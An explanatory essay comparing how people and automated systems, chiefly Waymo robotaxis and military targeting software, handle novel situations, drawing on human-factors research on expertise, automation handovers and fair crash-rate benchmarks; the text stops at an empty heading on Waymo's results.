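# Human and machine performance in unfamiliar situations, and tolerance of machine errors

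## Average safety, unfamiliar situations and tolerance of error

Machines now do some dangerous work that until recently only people did. Cars carry passengers through several American cities without a driver, and armed forces have software that proposes targets and use weapons that can attack without a further human order. Such a machine may do less harm than people on average but still do worse than people in unfamiliar situations. Many people also do not tolerate a machine's errors, even when the machine causes less harm overall.

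On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The police were running a "traffic break", which Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* explains is when officers slow and hold all lanes behind their patrol cars while somebody clears a hazard. Yet Waymo's published safety record, which covers city streets but not freeways, showed 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

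### The systems

An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and applies the term to the top three levels. At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over. At Level 4, the system drives without human help within its limits and brings the car to a safe stop if necessary. A Level 5 system would drive wherever a human driver can. A robotaxi, a ride-hailing car with an automated driving system and nobody at the wheel, fits Level 4. Cruise control and lane-centring that a driver supervises fall below Level 3, so crashes of cars with these features belong in a separate comparison.

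A system's operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds and weather in which it is approved to operate. Regulators can widen or narrow these limits. Waymo told California's utilities commission that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had added San Diego, Sacramento and other areas to the company's limits in November 2025. A year later, the department removed freeways. Operators also set their own restrictions. Before Waymo offers rides in snow and ice, it has to decide when it will slow, limit or pause its service (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*). Operating limits matter to any comparison with human drivers because they determine which situations the machine will encounter.

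Driverless cars can still get help from people through remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer a car's queries about a scene without steering it. In one of SAE International's examples, a car meets unannounced roadworks and signals that it cannot proceed. A person looks at the scene and supplies a new path, which the car then drives by itself. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects to the word "autonomous" for this reason and prefers "highly automated". Waymo replies that an independent audit found its cars to be autonomous by industry best practices. Waymo's crash record compares cars that have remote assistance with human drivers who work without it.

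Autonomous weapons and military decision support systems differ in when a person makes the last decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. One example is a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives on it. A decision support system is software that proposes targets or plans, which a person then accepts or rejects. Either can contribute to misidentification, which means taking a civilian, a friendly unit or a harmless object for a target. An autonomous weapon's error leads directly to an attack, while a person reviewing a decision support system's proposal has a chance to catch the error, depending on the time and information available.

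### Novel and ambiguous situations

Whether a situation is novel depends on whether the person or system in it has met it before, in experience or in training. Snow is novel to a driver who has never left Phoenix but familiar to one from Minneapolis. A fleet that pools the miles of all its cars also encounters many events that a single driver sees a few times in a lifetime. Waymo points out that, at millions of miles a week, pedestrians regularly appear from behind parked cars and other drivers regularly run red lights.

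A situation is ambiguous when the available evidence fits several interpretations that call for different actions. SAE International gives a good example, though it does not use the word. A car stops because it detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go on. Bags on roads are familiar, and the only difficulty is telling an empty one from something solid. Similarly, soldiers at a checkpoint may have seen a dozen cars approach too fast and still not know whether the next one holds an attacker or a frightened family. A situation can also be novel without being ambiguous. If a piece of machinery that no driver has ever seen lies across the whole road, the driver should brake whatever it is.

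Novelty comes in two kinds, and they put different demands on whoever has to respond:

- **New facts.** The goal and the rules of the task stay the same, but something in the scene is unfamiliar. The unannounced roadworks are a case of this: the car must still reach its destination without hitting anything, and only the route is in doubt. So is an enemy vehicle of a model that no training image contained.
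- **Changed rules.** The rules or the meaning of the task itself change. SAE International mentions a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign. The sign, the junction and the police car may all be perfectly familiar, and the correct action is now the opposite of the usual one.

The traffic break is a case of changed rules, because a gap between vehicles that a driver might ordinarily use had become a place where no car should go. Surrender in war is a sharper case. The law forbids attacking soldiers who surrender, although they wear the same uniforms as a minute earlier and may still have rifles at their feet. A targeting system could correctly identify every one of them as an enemy soldier and still be wrong to fire, so better recognition of uniforms would not prevent the error.

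Whether an event changes the rules or only the facts depends on which rules the person or system was acting on. For a driver who knows the general duty to obey the police and can tell when it applies, the patrol cars on that freeway were a new fact under an unchanged rule. For software whose working rules concern lanes, gaps and speeds, the same cars overturn those rules. Other events may change the rules for a human driver but only the facts for a machine. Roadworks are close to the border between the two kinds of change, since a row of cones can cancel the painted lanes. The distinction is still useful there because it directs attention to whether the machine failed to detect the cones or detected them and kept following the paint.

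### Three separate questions

Disputes about machine safety often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Aggregate safety is the harm per mile, mission or decision, averaged over all the conditions encountered. Finding out whether humans or machines do better on average requires a count of harmful events, a count of miles, missions or decisions, and a fair human figure for comparison. For robotaxis, that figure is the human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers adjusted to the same kinds of roads and places.

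Judging whether people or machines do better in unfamiliar situations requires evidence from novel or ambiguous conditions, and crashes are only part of that evidence. Waymo said that its cars' recent entries into a freeway construction zone involved no injuries or collisions, ABC News reported. A crash rate leaves out such entries, however badly the system misread the scene.

Which errors people will accept is a matter of judgement for passengers, voters, soldiers and regulators, and crash statistics cannot settle it. Two current standards differ widely. UN News (2026) describes a United Nations regulation, adopted in June 2026, that requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Reimer, in the interview with Sataua, accepts human drivers as a starting point but thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand.

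An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence on the others. A ban shows that a regulator will not tolerate certain errors, but not that the machine crashes more often than people. Waymo says it provides half a million rides a week, but this does not show that its cars handle odd situations well, since passengers may never have encountered one. Inferring good performance in unfamiliar conditions from a good average causes the most trouble, and simple arithmetic shows how wrong that inference can be.

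### How an average combines ordinary and unusual conditions

Divide all the miles that a driver or a fleet covers into ordinary and unusual ones, and let p be the share of unusual miles. Then:

average rate = (1 − p) × ordinary rate + p × unusual rate

"Unusual" is a proxy here for "novel", because analysts can at least try to count miles driven in rare conditions, while what is new varies from driver to driver. An unusual situation may not be novel to a fleet that has trained thoroughly on it.

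Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million ordinary miles and 40 per million unusual miles. The machine has 0.5 and 80. If 1% of miles are unusual, the averages are:

- humans: 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 40 = 4.36 injury crashes per million miles
- machine: 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 80 = 1.295, or about 1.30

The machine is 70% safer overall but twice as dangerous in unusual conditions, so a company and its critics could each accurately quote one of these figures.

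The value of p determines whether there is an overall advantage and how large it is. With the four invented rates held fixed, the averages change with p as follows.

| Share of unusual miles | Humans, crashes per million miles | Machine, crashes per million miles | Machine compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.04 | 0.58 | 86% lower |
| 1% | 4.36 | 1.30 | 70% lower |
| 5% | 5.80 | 4.48 | 23% lower |
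| 8% | 6.88 | 6.86 | about equal |
| 10% | 7.60 | 8.45 | 11% higher |

The advantage disappears when p reaches about 8%. Setting the two averages equal gives 4 + 36p = 0.5 + 79.5p, so p = 3.5 / 43.5, or 8.05%. The machine has 3.5 fewer crashes per million ordinary miles and 40 more per million unusual ones, so it needs a little over eleven ordinary miles to make up for each unusual mile.

At p = 1%, unusual conditions account for 0.8 of the machine's 1.295 crashes per million miles (62%), compared with 0.4 of human drivers' 4.36 (about 9%). Anyone who followed the machine's crashes in the news would correctly conclude that it fails mostly in unusual conditions, even though it would have fewer than a third as many crashes per mile as human drivers.

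The crash rate in unusual conditions cannot be calculated from the average alone. Because the ordinary rate cannot fall below zero, the unusual rate can be at most the average divided by p, the share of miles that are unusual. Someone who knew only that the invented machine averaged 1.30 crashes, with 1% of its miles unusual, could conclude only that its unusual rate was between zero and 130, compared with 40 for people. For a given average, this range widens as unusual conditions become rarer.

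This limits Waymo's argument that its crash rates would not be so much lower than people's if its system could not handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. The argument is sound for common hazards, such as drivers who run red lights, because failures to handle them would soon show in the average crash rate. It is much weaker for conditions that make up one mile in 100,000, because a machine that crashed once in every hundred miles of those conditions would add only 0.1 crashes per million miles to its overall rate.

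An operator can also improve a machine's average without improving the machine, by keeping it out of conditions it handles badly. Operating limits that exclude snow or freeways lower p, so the average falls while the unusual rate stays the same. These limits prevent injuries, and a fair benchmark applies them to the human figures too. Waymo says that the cities in its record have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its data nor the human benchmark includes snow. The comparison therefore holds only for those places and that weather. When a service expands, p may rise, and the unusual rate may rise too if the new places have kinds of hazards the system has never encountered.

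The formula also works for war, with missions or decisions in place of miles, but p, the share of unusual cases, is much less stable. Other road users mostly want traffic to flow predictably, while an opponent in battle has a strong reason to create unfamiliar conditions with decoys, camouflage or new tactics, especially where these make the other side's machines fail. If an army measures p in its own exercises, the result may be far too low for the fighting that follows.

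One remedy would be to measure the ordinary and unusual rates separately, for both people and machines. This requires crash counts and the number of miles people drive in each condition, and the mileage is harder to obtain. Waymo explains that the public mileage figures behind its benchmark are annual averages, which cannot separate night from day. Such data also cannot show how many miles people drive through police traffic breaks. Most evidence about unfamiliar situations therefore comes from single incidents, recall reports and experiments, which show how a person or a machine goes wrong better than they show how often.

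## How people and machines respond to the unfamiliar, and which task features favour each

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how the United States should design its air traffic control system. To help decide which duties should go to people and which to machines, he and his nine co-authors drew up eleven comparisons that engineers still cite. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them. Fitts's group thought that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general conclusion) and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive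 work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. The list favours people in unfamiliar situations, because improvisation, induction and judgement are needed when no procedure fits.

Parts of the list are out of date. De Winter and Dodou noted in 2011 that computers already beat people at chess and, in some circumstances, at recognising faces. Fitts's group had cautioned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. In 1962 Fitts called his own effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and an engineer could presumably build a machine to match. On this view, a job that only people can do reflects a gap in psychology and may not be a lasting human strength. Machine learning has since made that understanding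 less necessary, because engineers can train a system on examples of a task that nobody can describe exactly.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), reject such lists altogether because they treat abilities as fixed and separable, as though an engineer could replace a weak human part with a strong machine part. They argue that automation changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, which creates new strengths and weaknesses that nobody planned. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to get people and machines to work together. De Winter and Dodou answer that this advice is hard to test and does not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function.

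The objection is strongest when a person and a machine share a job, as a pilot and an autopilot do. It is weaker for a robotaxi, although people still provide remote assistance. In both cases, looking at how people and machines approach an unfamiliar task helps explain when each will fail, which a list of their abilities does not.

### How people handle an unfamiliar situation

Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, set out an influential account in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). He described three levels of behaviour:

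- **Skill.** A practised person acts smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle or keeping a car in its lane.
- **Rule.** The person recognises a familiar kind of situation and applies a stored rule or procedure, such as stopping at a red light or following the checklist for an engine warning.
- **Knowledge.** No stored rule fits. The person has to state the goal, form a mental model of how the system or scene works, and test possible plans against that model or by trial and error.

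People often struggle to switch from following rules to reasoning from knowledge, because a familiar sign keeps prompting the rule they associate with it. Rasmussen quotes testimony to Congress from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. One operator had taken a high gauge reading to mean excess water in the system, because it did mean that in the emergencies the designers had anticipated. Another said that the crew kept trying to determine which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for their situation. The familiar gauge reading had a different meaning in this accident, so the crew's training pointed them towards the wrong conclusion.

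Experienced people manage many unusual situations without reaching Rasmussen's third level. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study commissioned by the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each of whom described an unusual incident. The researchers examined 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently, and found signs that he had compared options at fewer than 12% of them. At more than 80%, he recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the usual action for that type.

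Klein's team called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander thinks of one plausible action and imagines carrying it out in the building in front of him. If he foresees a problem, he modifies the action, and he considers another only if he can't make the first one work. The evidence is the commanders' memories, and the study describes how they chose without rating their choices. However, the interviewers looked first for deliberate comparison of options and asked about other strategies only when they found none, so the method was biased against the result they got. All these decisions were made at unusual fires. Most of an unusual fire is apparently still familiar to someone who has seen hundreds, and much of what looks like improvisation is recognition combined with some imagination.

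Much of what is unfamiliar on the road is other people's behaviour, and drivers deal with it by guessing what the others want. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Missy Cummings (2021) describes a crash in which the driver of a tractor-trailer backed up very slowly to gain room to manoeuvre, expecting the driverless shuttle behind to back up as well. Most human drivers would have understood and given way, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not drive in reverse. The truck driver had also misread the situation, not knowing that the shuttle had no driver. Drivers can read one another's intentions partly because each assumes that the other is a person with the same habits, and that assumption fails when one of them is a machine.

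People also fill gaps by analogy with what they know. A driver who sees a red shape behind a branch treats it as a stop sign, and one who sees a lane marking half covered by snow works out where the rest must be. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, calls this use of expectation and context to fill in what people cannot see top-down reasoning. It can also guide much larger decisions. In 2009 the captain of a US Airways aircraft that had lost thrust had to choose between landing in the Hudson River and landing at a nearby airport. Cummings attributes his choice of the river to a quick mental simulation based on long experience. The aircraft's control system helped him by automatically trimming the plane and computing the ideal glide speed, which pilots find difficult to maintain by hand.

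### Where people fail

Cummings estimates that everyone has a lag of about half a second between nerve signal and muscle movement. A car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. Even a routine response takes at least this long. A surprised driver must also interpret the scene, and a driver who finds that no rule fits must think of a plan, while the car keeps moving.

According to Cummings, people can also sustain focused watching for only 20 to 30 minutes, which is far shorter than a night drive or a sentry's shift.

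Time pressure impairs reasoning as well as reactions. Klein and colleagues reviewed earlier laboratory work in which training people in analytical decision strategies helped when they had enough time, but not when time was restricted. In two experiments by Howell, time pressure reduced people's ability to apply even their own decision rules. Fire commanders avoid some of this trouble because they can quickly recognise a fire as similar to ones they have seen. Someone who has not seen similar fires has to fall back on slow analysis when there is no time for it.

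People also forget what they have learned. *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2017) reports that when 20 qualified Boeing 737 pilots had to name the three ways in which the aircraft's automatic approach mode disengages, three pilots knew all three and seven could not name any. Fourteen named a method that does not exist, which is arguably worse than giving no answer, since a pilot who believes in a false method may try it in an emergency.

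Even long experience may include too few failures to learn from. Cummings observes that a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the instruments gave the crew false information, and she attributes the crash to the pilots' lack of knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty. Compared with the Hudson landing, the accident suggests that only some people are better at handling the unfamiliar, namely those who have had enough practice with failures.

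New drivers show the same thing on a much larger scale. A large share of ordinary driving is unfamiliar to them, and they crash at an especially high rate in their first months of driving alone, on roads that their parents find easy. In terms of Rasmussen's levels, this may be because steering and lane-keeping still take conscious attention, which leaves less for the traffic, and because new drivers have few stored rules and must keep working things out.

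### When to trust experience

Klein later studied how much practice intuition requires, and of what kind, with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. They had expected to disagree but mostly did not. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The surroundings must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

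Fire commanders and neonatal intensive care nurses usually meet both conditions. Some of these nurses could detect serious infections before blood tests did, though at first they could not explain how. Stock-pickers do not meet the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Even a veteran fire commander can fail to meet the second. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the structure's heat shielding, where a commander would not have learned the relevant cues from ordinary buildings.

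Kahneman and Klein write that one mark of real expertise is noticing when a situation is anomalous. A good physician, for example, realises that a case fits no familiar category and starts a deliberate search. But people are poor at telling which of their intuitions come from skill and which from guesswork, because they feel equally confident in both. Their confidence depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent, even when it is weak. An experienced firefighter may therefore notice that a skyscraper fire looks strange and still be too sure about what to do.

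Kahneman and Klein also ask when an algorithm outperforms a person. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which the algorithm did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. Much of the algorithms' advantage came from consistency. In an older experiment, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles, and a researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models almost always did better than the clinicians they were based on, because a model gives the same answer to the same profile every time.

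Kahneman and Klein use such results to identify two conditions in which algorithms do much better than people. In the first, cues are weak and noisy, so people miss faint patterns and apply the ones they find inconsistently. In the second, the surroundings are highly predictable, and people know what to do but sometimes stop paying attention. Ordinary driving is close to the second condition, so a machine could be much safer overall than human drivers just because it doesn't get distracted by things like phones.

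### How a machine handles an unfamiliar situation

An automated driving system repeats four steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and laser rangefinders measure the scene. Classification software assigns labels such as "cyclist" or "traffic cone" to parts of those measurements. Prediction software estimates where each labelled object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software ranks the hazards on each possible path and picks the path with the best expected outcome. Some developers train one large network to do several of these steps together.

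Things can go wrong at any step. In the keynote talk *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) sorted problems from California's 2022 and 2023 crash data into categories including perception, planning and unexpected actions by others.

Machine perception is characteristically weak when input differs from the training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. A classifier learns from thousands of labelled images which visual patterns go with which label. Cummings explained in 2021 that a small change could break this match. The classifier might not recognise a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident, or lane markings half covered with snow. Fitting a new kind of sensor can cause a shift even on a familiar road, because its measurements differ from the old ones. People also have trouble with unfamiliar conditions, such as a first snowstorm, but they can usually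 still recognise a motorcycle that has fallen over.

A shifted input does not necessarily produce a low score. Many classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities that must add up to one across the labels they know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has only three labels and an unfamiliar object gets raw scores of 6 for "plastic bag", 2 for "cardboard box" and 1 for "animal". The usual conversion, called softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total:

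P(bag) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) = 403.4 / 413.5 ≈ 98%

A classifier with only three labels may score an object as 98% "bag" when it is none of the three, perhaps a lump of concrete in torn sheeting. The score means only that "bag" fits far better than the other two labels. This is confident misclassification, and engineers try to catch it with extra checks for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Human overconfidence is fairly similar, because a person can also feel sure of an answer when the alternatives look poor, without good evidence for the answer itself.

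The error then affects the choice of action. Let the harm from hitting something solid be 1,000 units and the harm from braking hard be 10, since the car behind may run into this one. If p is the probability that the object is solid, driving on has an expected harm of 1,000p, so the planner should brake whenever p exceeds 1%. Suppose the classifier puts p at 0.5%. The planner then calculates an expected harm of 5 for driving on, which is less than the 10 for braking, so it drives on. If one in five objects of this odd kind is solid, the true expected harm of driving on was 200, twenty times that of braking. A planner can also choose badly when its probabilities are accurate, if its designers have ranked the hazards badly, as recalls of robotaxi software show.

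People can also cause failures deliberately, without any unusual weather or debris. Cummings cites researchers who put four black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a vision system label it a 45 mph speed limit. Others changed a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. A human driver would still have recognised the stop sign. An army has to assume that its opponent is looking for similar ways to fool its systems.

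Machines can respond to uncertainty by stopping, which people do less readily. In *Ironies of Automation*, a psychologist's study of industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. This suits a delivery robot on a pavement, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop and has to stay stable instead. For a robotaxi, the risk depends on where it stops. Pulling over in a quiet street causes a delay of a few minutes, while stopping in a freeway lane or across the path of a fire engine creates a new hazard. The shuttle in Cummings's example needed to reverse, so standing still did not help. Stopping lets a machine survive a situation that its software has misinterpreted, provided that the place is safe and something triggers the stop, which a confident misclassification may never do.

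After a failure, developers can correct the software and send the new version to every car, whereas human drivers don't learn overnight from a stranger's crash. But the same updates can also spread faults to every car. If a thousand human drivers meet a strange set of roadworks, some will misread it, but most will probably get through. If a thousand cars with identical software meet the same roadworks and one can't handle the layout, the rest probably can't either. A fleet's mistakes can therefore come in clusters, even when the total is low.

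Cummings called fixing failures one at a time "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", because each new sensor and each new condition requires more data. Simulation makes this easier. Engineers can take a recorded drive, add a fallen tree or a person in a wheelchair chasing a duck, and run the software through thousands of variations, so that some novel situations become familiar before any car meets them on the road. But a person or a generative model has to invent the event first, and simulated people behave only as their designers assume. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the simulators used to train human operators have the same gap, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

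Driving models that reason in language, a prominent line of work in 2025 and 2026, address a different weakness, which is that a conventional system may need many examples of an event such as a police traffic break. These models describe the scene in words as well as planning a path for the car, and they draw on general knowledge from text as well as recorded driving. A model with general knowledge of police authority might infer that patrol cars across every lane mean "wait", even if its driving data included no such scene. It would then be working at what Rasmussen called the knowledge level. However, the model has to finish reasoning before the car reaches the patrol cars, and a sensible description is useful only if the planned path agrees with it.

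### Which levels a machine can take over

In 2014, Cummings built on Rasmussen's work to ask what engineers should automate. She added a fourth level, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge in very different conditions, and argued that uncertainty rises with each level.

| Level | Example | Cummings's assessment in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding an aircraft's altitude, heading and speed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
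| Rule | Finding and following the procedure for an engine warning | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Choosing between a river and an airport after losing thrust | Machines can help to organise and filter the data |
| Expertise | Making sense of a situation with many unknowns | People are superior, with machines as aids |

Reliable sensing matters at every level. Self-driving mining trucks do well on a fixed route in all weather, and follow it so exactly that engineers have to program in some variation to keep the wheels from cutting ruts. A computed route can be useless if the data omit a crash or a storm, even though explicit traffic rules make path planning seem just as suitable for automation. More generally, Cummings argues that an algorithm can take into account only the variables its designers included.

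The boundary she drew has moved since then. In 2014 she thought even a traffic policeman's gestures were extremely difficult for a driverless car, and in 2021 she wrote that machine learning "fundamentally" lacks top-down reasoning. Robotaxis now handle skill-based and rule-based tasks on city streets every day, and general-purpose language models reason about context and causes well enough that "fundamentally" looks wrong. Her view of the role of uncertainty has held up better, because a system that can reason about a clear description of a scene may still fail if its sensors supply the wrong description.

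### Task features and the predicted winner

From these accounts, we can predict whether each task feature should favour people or machines. Much of the basis comes from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm: confidence that the list of variables is adequate, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the expense, and little chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.

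| Task feature | Predicted winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A response is due within about a second | Machine | People need half a second just to move, and longer to interpret a surprise |
| There are many facts to hold at once | Machine | Human attention narrows under load, and memory fades |
| Goals and rules stay the same | Machine; a person if they change midway | Designers fix the measure of success in advance |
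| There are many similar past cases | Machine; with few, a person who has related experience | Training needs examples, while analogy can work from one or two |
| Success depends on reading intentions | Person | People share habits and expectations, though common behaviour is learnable from data |
| There is a safe way to stop | Machine | Stopping can stand in for understanding |
| Feedback is quick and clear | Person gains most; if it is slow or noisy, a machine, given good records | Intuition needs prompt correction, while statistics can use old records |
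| An opponent adapts | Person, unless fixed rules limit the opponent | New tactics make past cases misleading |

Quick feedback removes the handicap that makes people do so badly at long-range forecasting, where they may wait years to learn that they were wrong. It also helps machines, so it does not guarantee that a person will do better. If nobody records the outcome, neither people nor machines can learn from it, and a confident answer from either deserves little trust.

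Chess opponents adapt constantly, but computers still beat them because the rules limit every possible move and a program can practise against itself without end. No such rules limit an enemy in war, who can change what the evidence means by disguising a missile launcher as a milk lorry. Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker, as uncertain but still regular enough for skill to improve results, so experience can help an officer. But experience of the last war can also mislead him, just as old training data can mislead a machine.

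Most real tasks combine several features. When a child runs out from behind a parked car, the goal is fixed, the type of event is familiar, and there is less than a second or two to respond. All three features favour the machine. In the San Francisco police traffic break, by contrast, the permitted action had changed, the officers' intention mattered, similar cases were rare, and the freeway was a poor place to stop. Based on the table, we would expect a reasonably alert person to do better there.

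Other tasks have some features that favour the machine and some that favour the person. When a missile approaches a ship, the crew may have only seconds to respond, which favours the machine, but the attacker may have disguised the missile or launched many decoys, which favours the person. Adding up the rows that favour each cannot settle such a case, and perhaps neither a person nor a machine will do the task well. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that Fitts's list also ignores tasks that both do badly.

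### The handover problem

Having the machine do the routine work and a person take over when something strange happens tends to fail, although the table seems to support it. Bainbridge explained why in 1983. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are the hardest parts of the job, and automating the rest makes the operator worse at them.

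Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may handle the plant like a beginner when he takes over. He may overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the swinging dials reflect the original fault or his own response to it. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet by the time the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and he needs more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

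Automating ordinary driving leaves people with little practice. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, 1% of them in unusual conditions, has 9,900 ordinary miles in which to keep up basic skills. If a machine drives those miles, the person drives only 100 miles a year, all of them difficult.

The operator also lacks current knowledge of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm in an automated plant has had no such preparation, and must either act on minimal information or spend time finding out more. She concluded that only a reliable automatic response can deal with a failure that develops within seconds, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build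 the plant.

The person may also not notice the failure at all. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator first learns of the fault when it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and thought it a mistake to copy the gradual decline in performance that engineers admired in people.

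Checking the machine's decisions is no easier. If designers brought in a computer because it considers more factors more quickly than a person can, a person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can at best judge whether they look acceptable. Kahneman and Klein recommend that people supervise algorithms, but they raise a similar concern that operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. A soldier who has a minute to review a target proposed by software faces the same difficulty.

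According to de Winter and Dodou, the 1951 report by Fitts's group urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. It also predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their manual skill. Young et al., in *Driving automation*, cite later aviation accident investigations that found boredom, overload and over-reliance on automation among the causes of fatal crashes, and they expected the same problems in cars. Cummings's 2021 paper describes several fatal car crashes. Tesla drivers died while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that failed to detect objects directly ahead, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a human supervisor was on board. In each case, she writes, an inattentive driver did not realise that the car still needed human judgement.

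Taking the driver out of the car removes the dangerous half-second handover, but a slower one remains. When a robotaxi stops and requests remote assistance, the assistant has time to look around, unlike a Tesla driver heading for a stationary lorry. But the assistant has not been following the drive, sees only what the cameras show, and receives mainly the scenes the car could not resolve. The car may not request help if it has misread a scene with high confidence.

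Bainbridge mostly recommended practice. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators, with the emphasis on general strategies because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. She also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. She suggested that highly successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get so little practice at work, although the expense is hardest to justify for systems that seldom fail.

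## Crash records of robotaxis and human drivers

Ordinary city driving has most of the features that should favour a machine. The rules rarely change, similar cases are plentiful, and much of the danger comes from lapses of attention. Waymo's robotaxis, at least, have now driven far enough to test whether machines do better, and the company publishes their mileage. Through June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about nine-tenths of them in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

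### How to make the comparison fair

Robotaxi companies report far more minor incidents than human drivers do. Until June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required them to report almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites a report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. Counting every reported crash would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

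Waymo therefore compares only crashes that are recorded fairly reliably for both robotaxis and human drivers: those that cause any injury, those in which an airbag inflates, and those that cause serious injury or death. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers must also use the same unit. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles and then hits a car from outside its fleet has one crash per 100 miles. Comparing that with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make an equally safe robotaxi look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles per mile for both robotaxis and human drivers.

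Waymo's human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's percentage advantage in a city therefore depends heavily on how often people crash there.

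The last adjustment accounts for crashes that human drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that police do not hear about 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the police count by 0.68 to correct for this raises the overall benchmark from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the uncorrected benchmark. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably favor human drivers slightly.

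### Waymo's results

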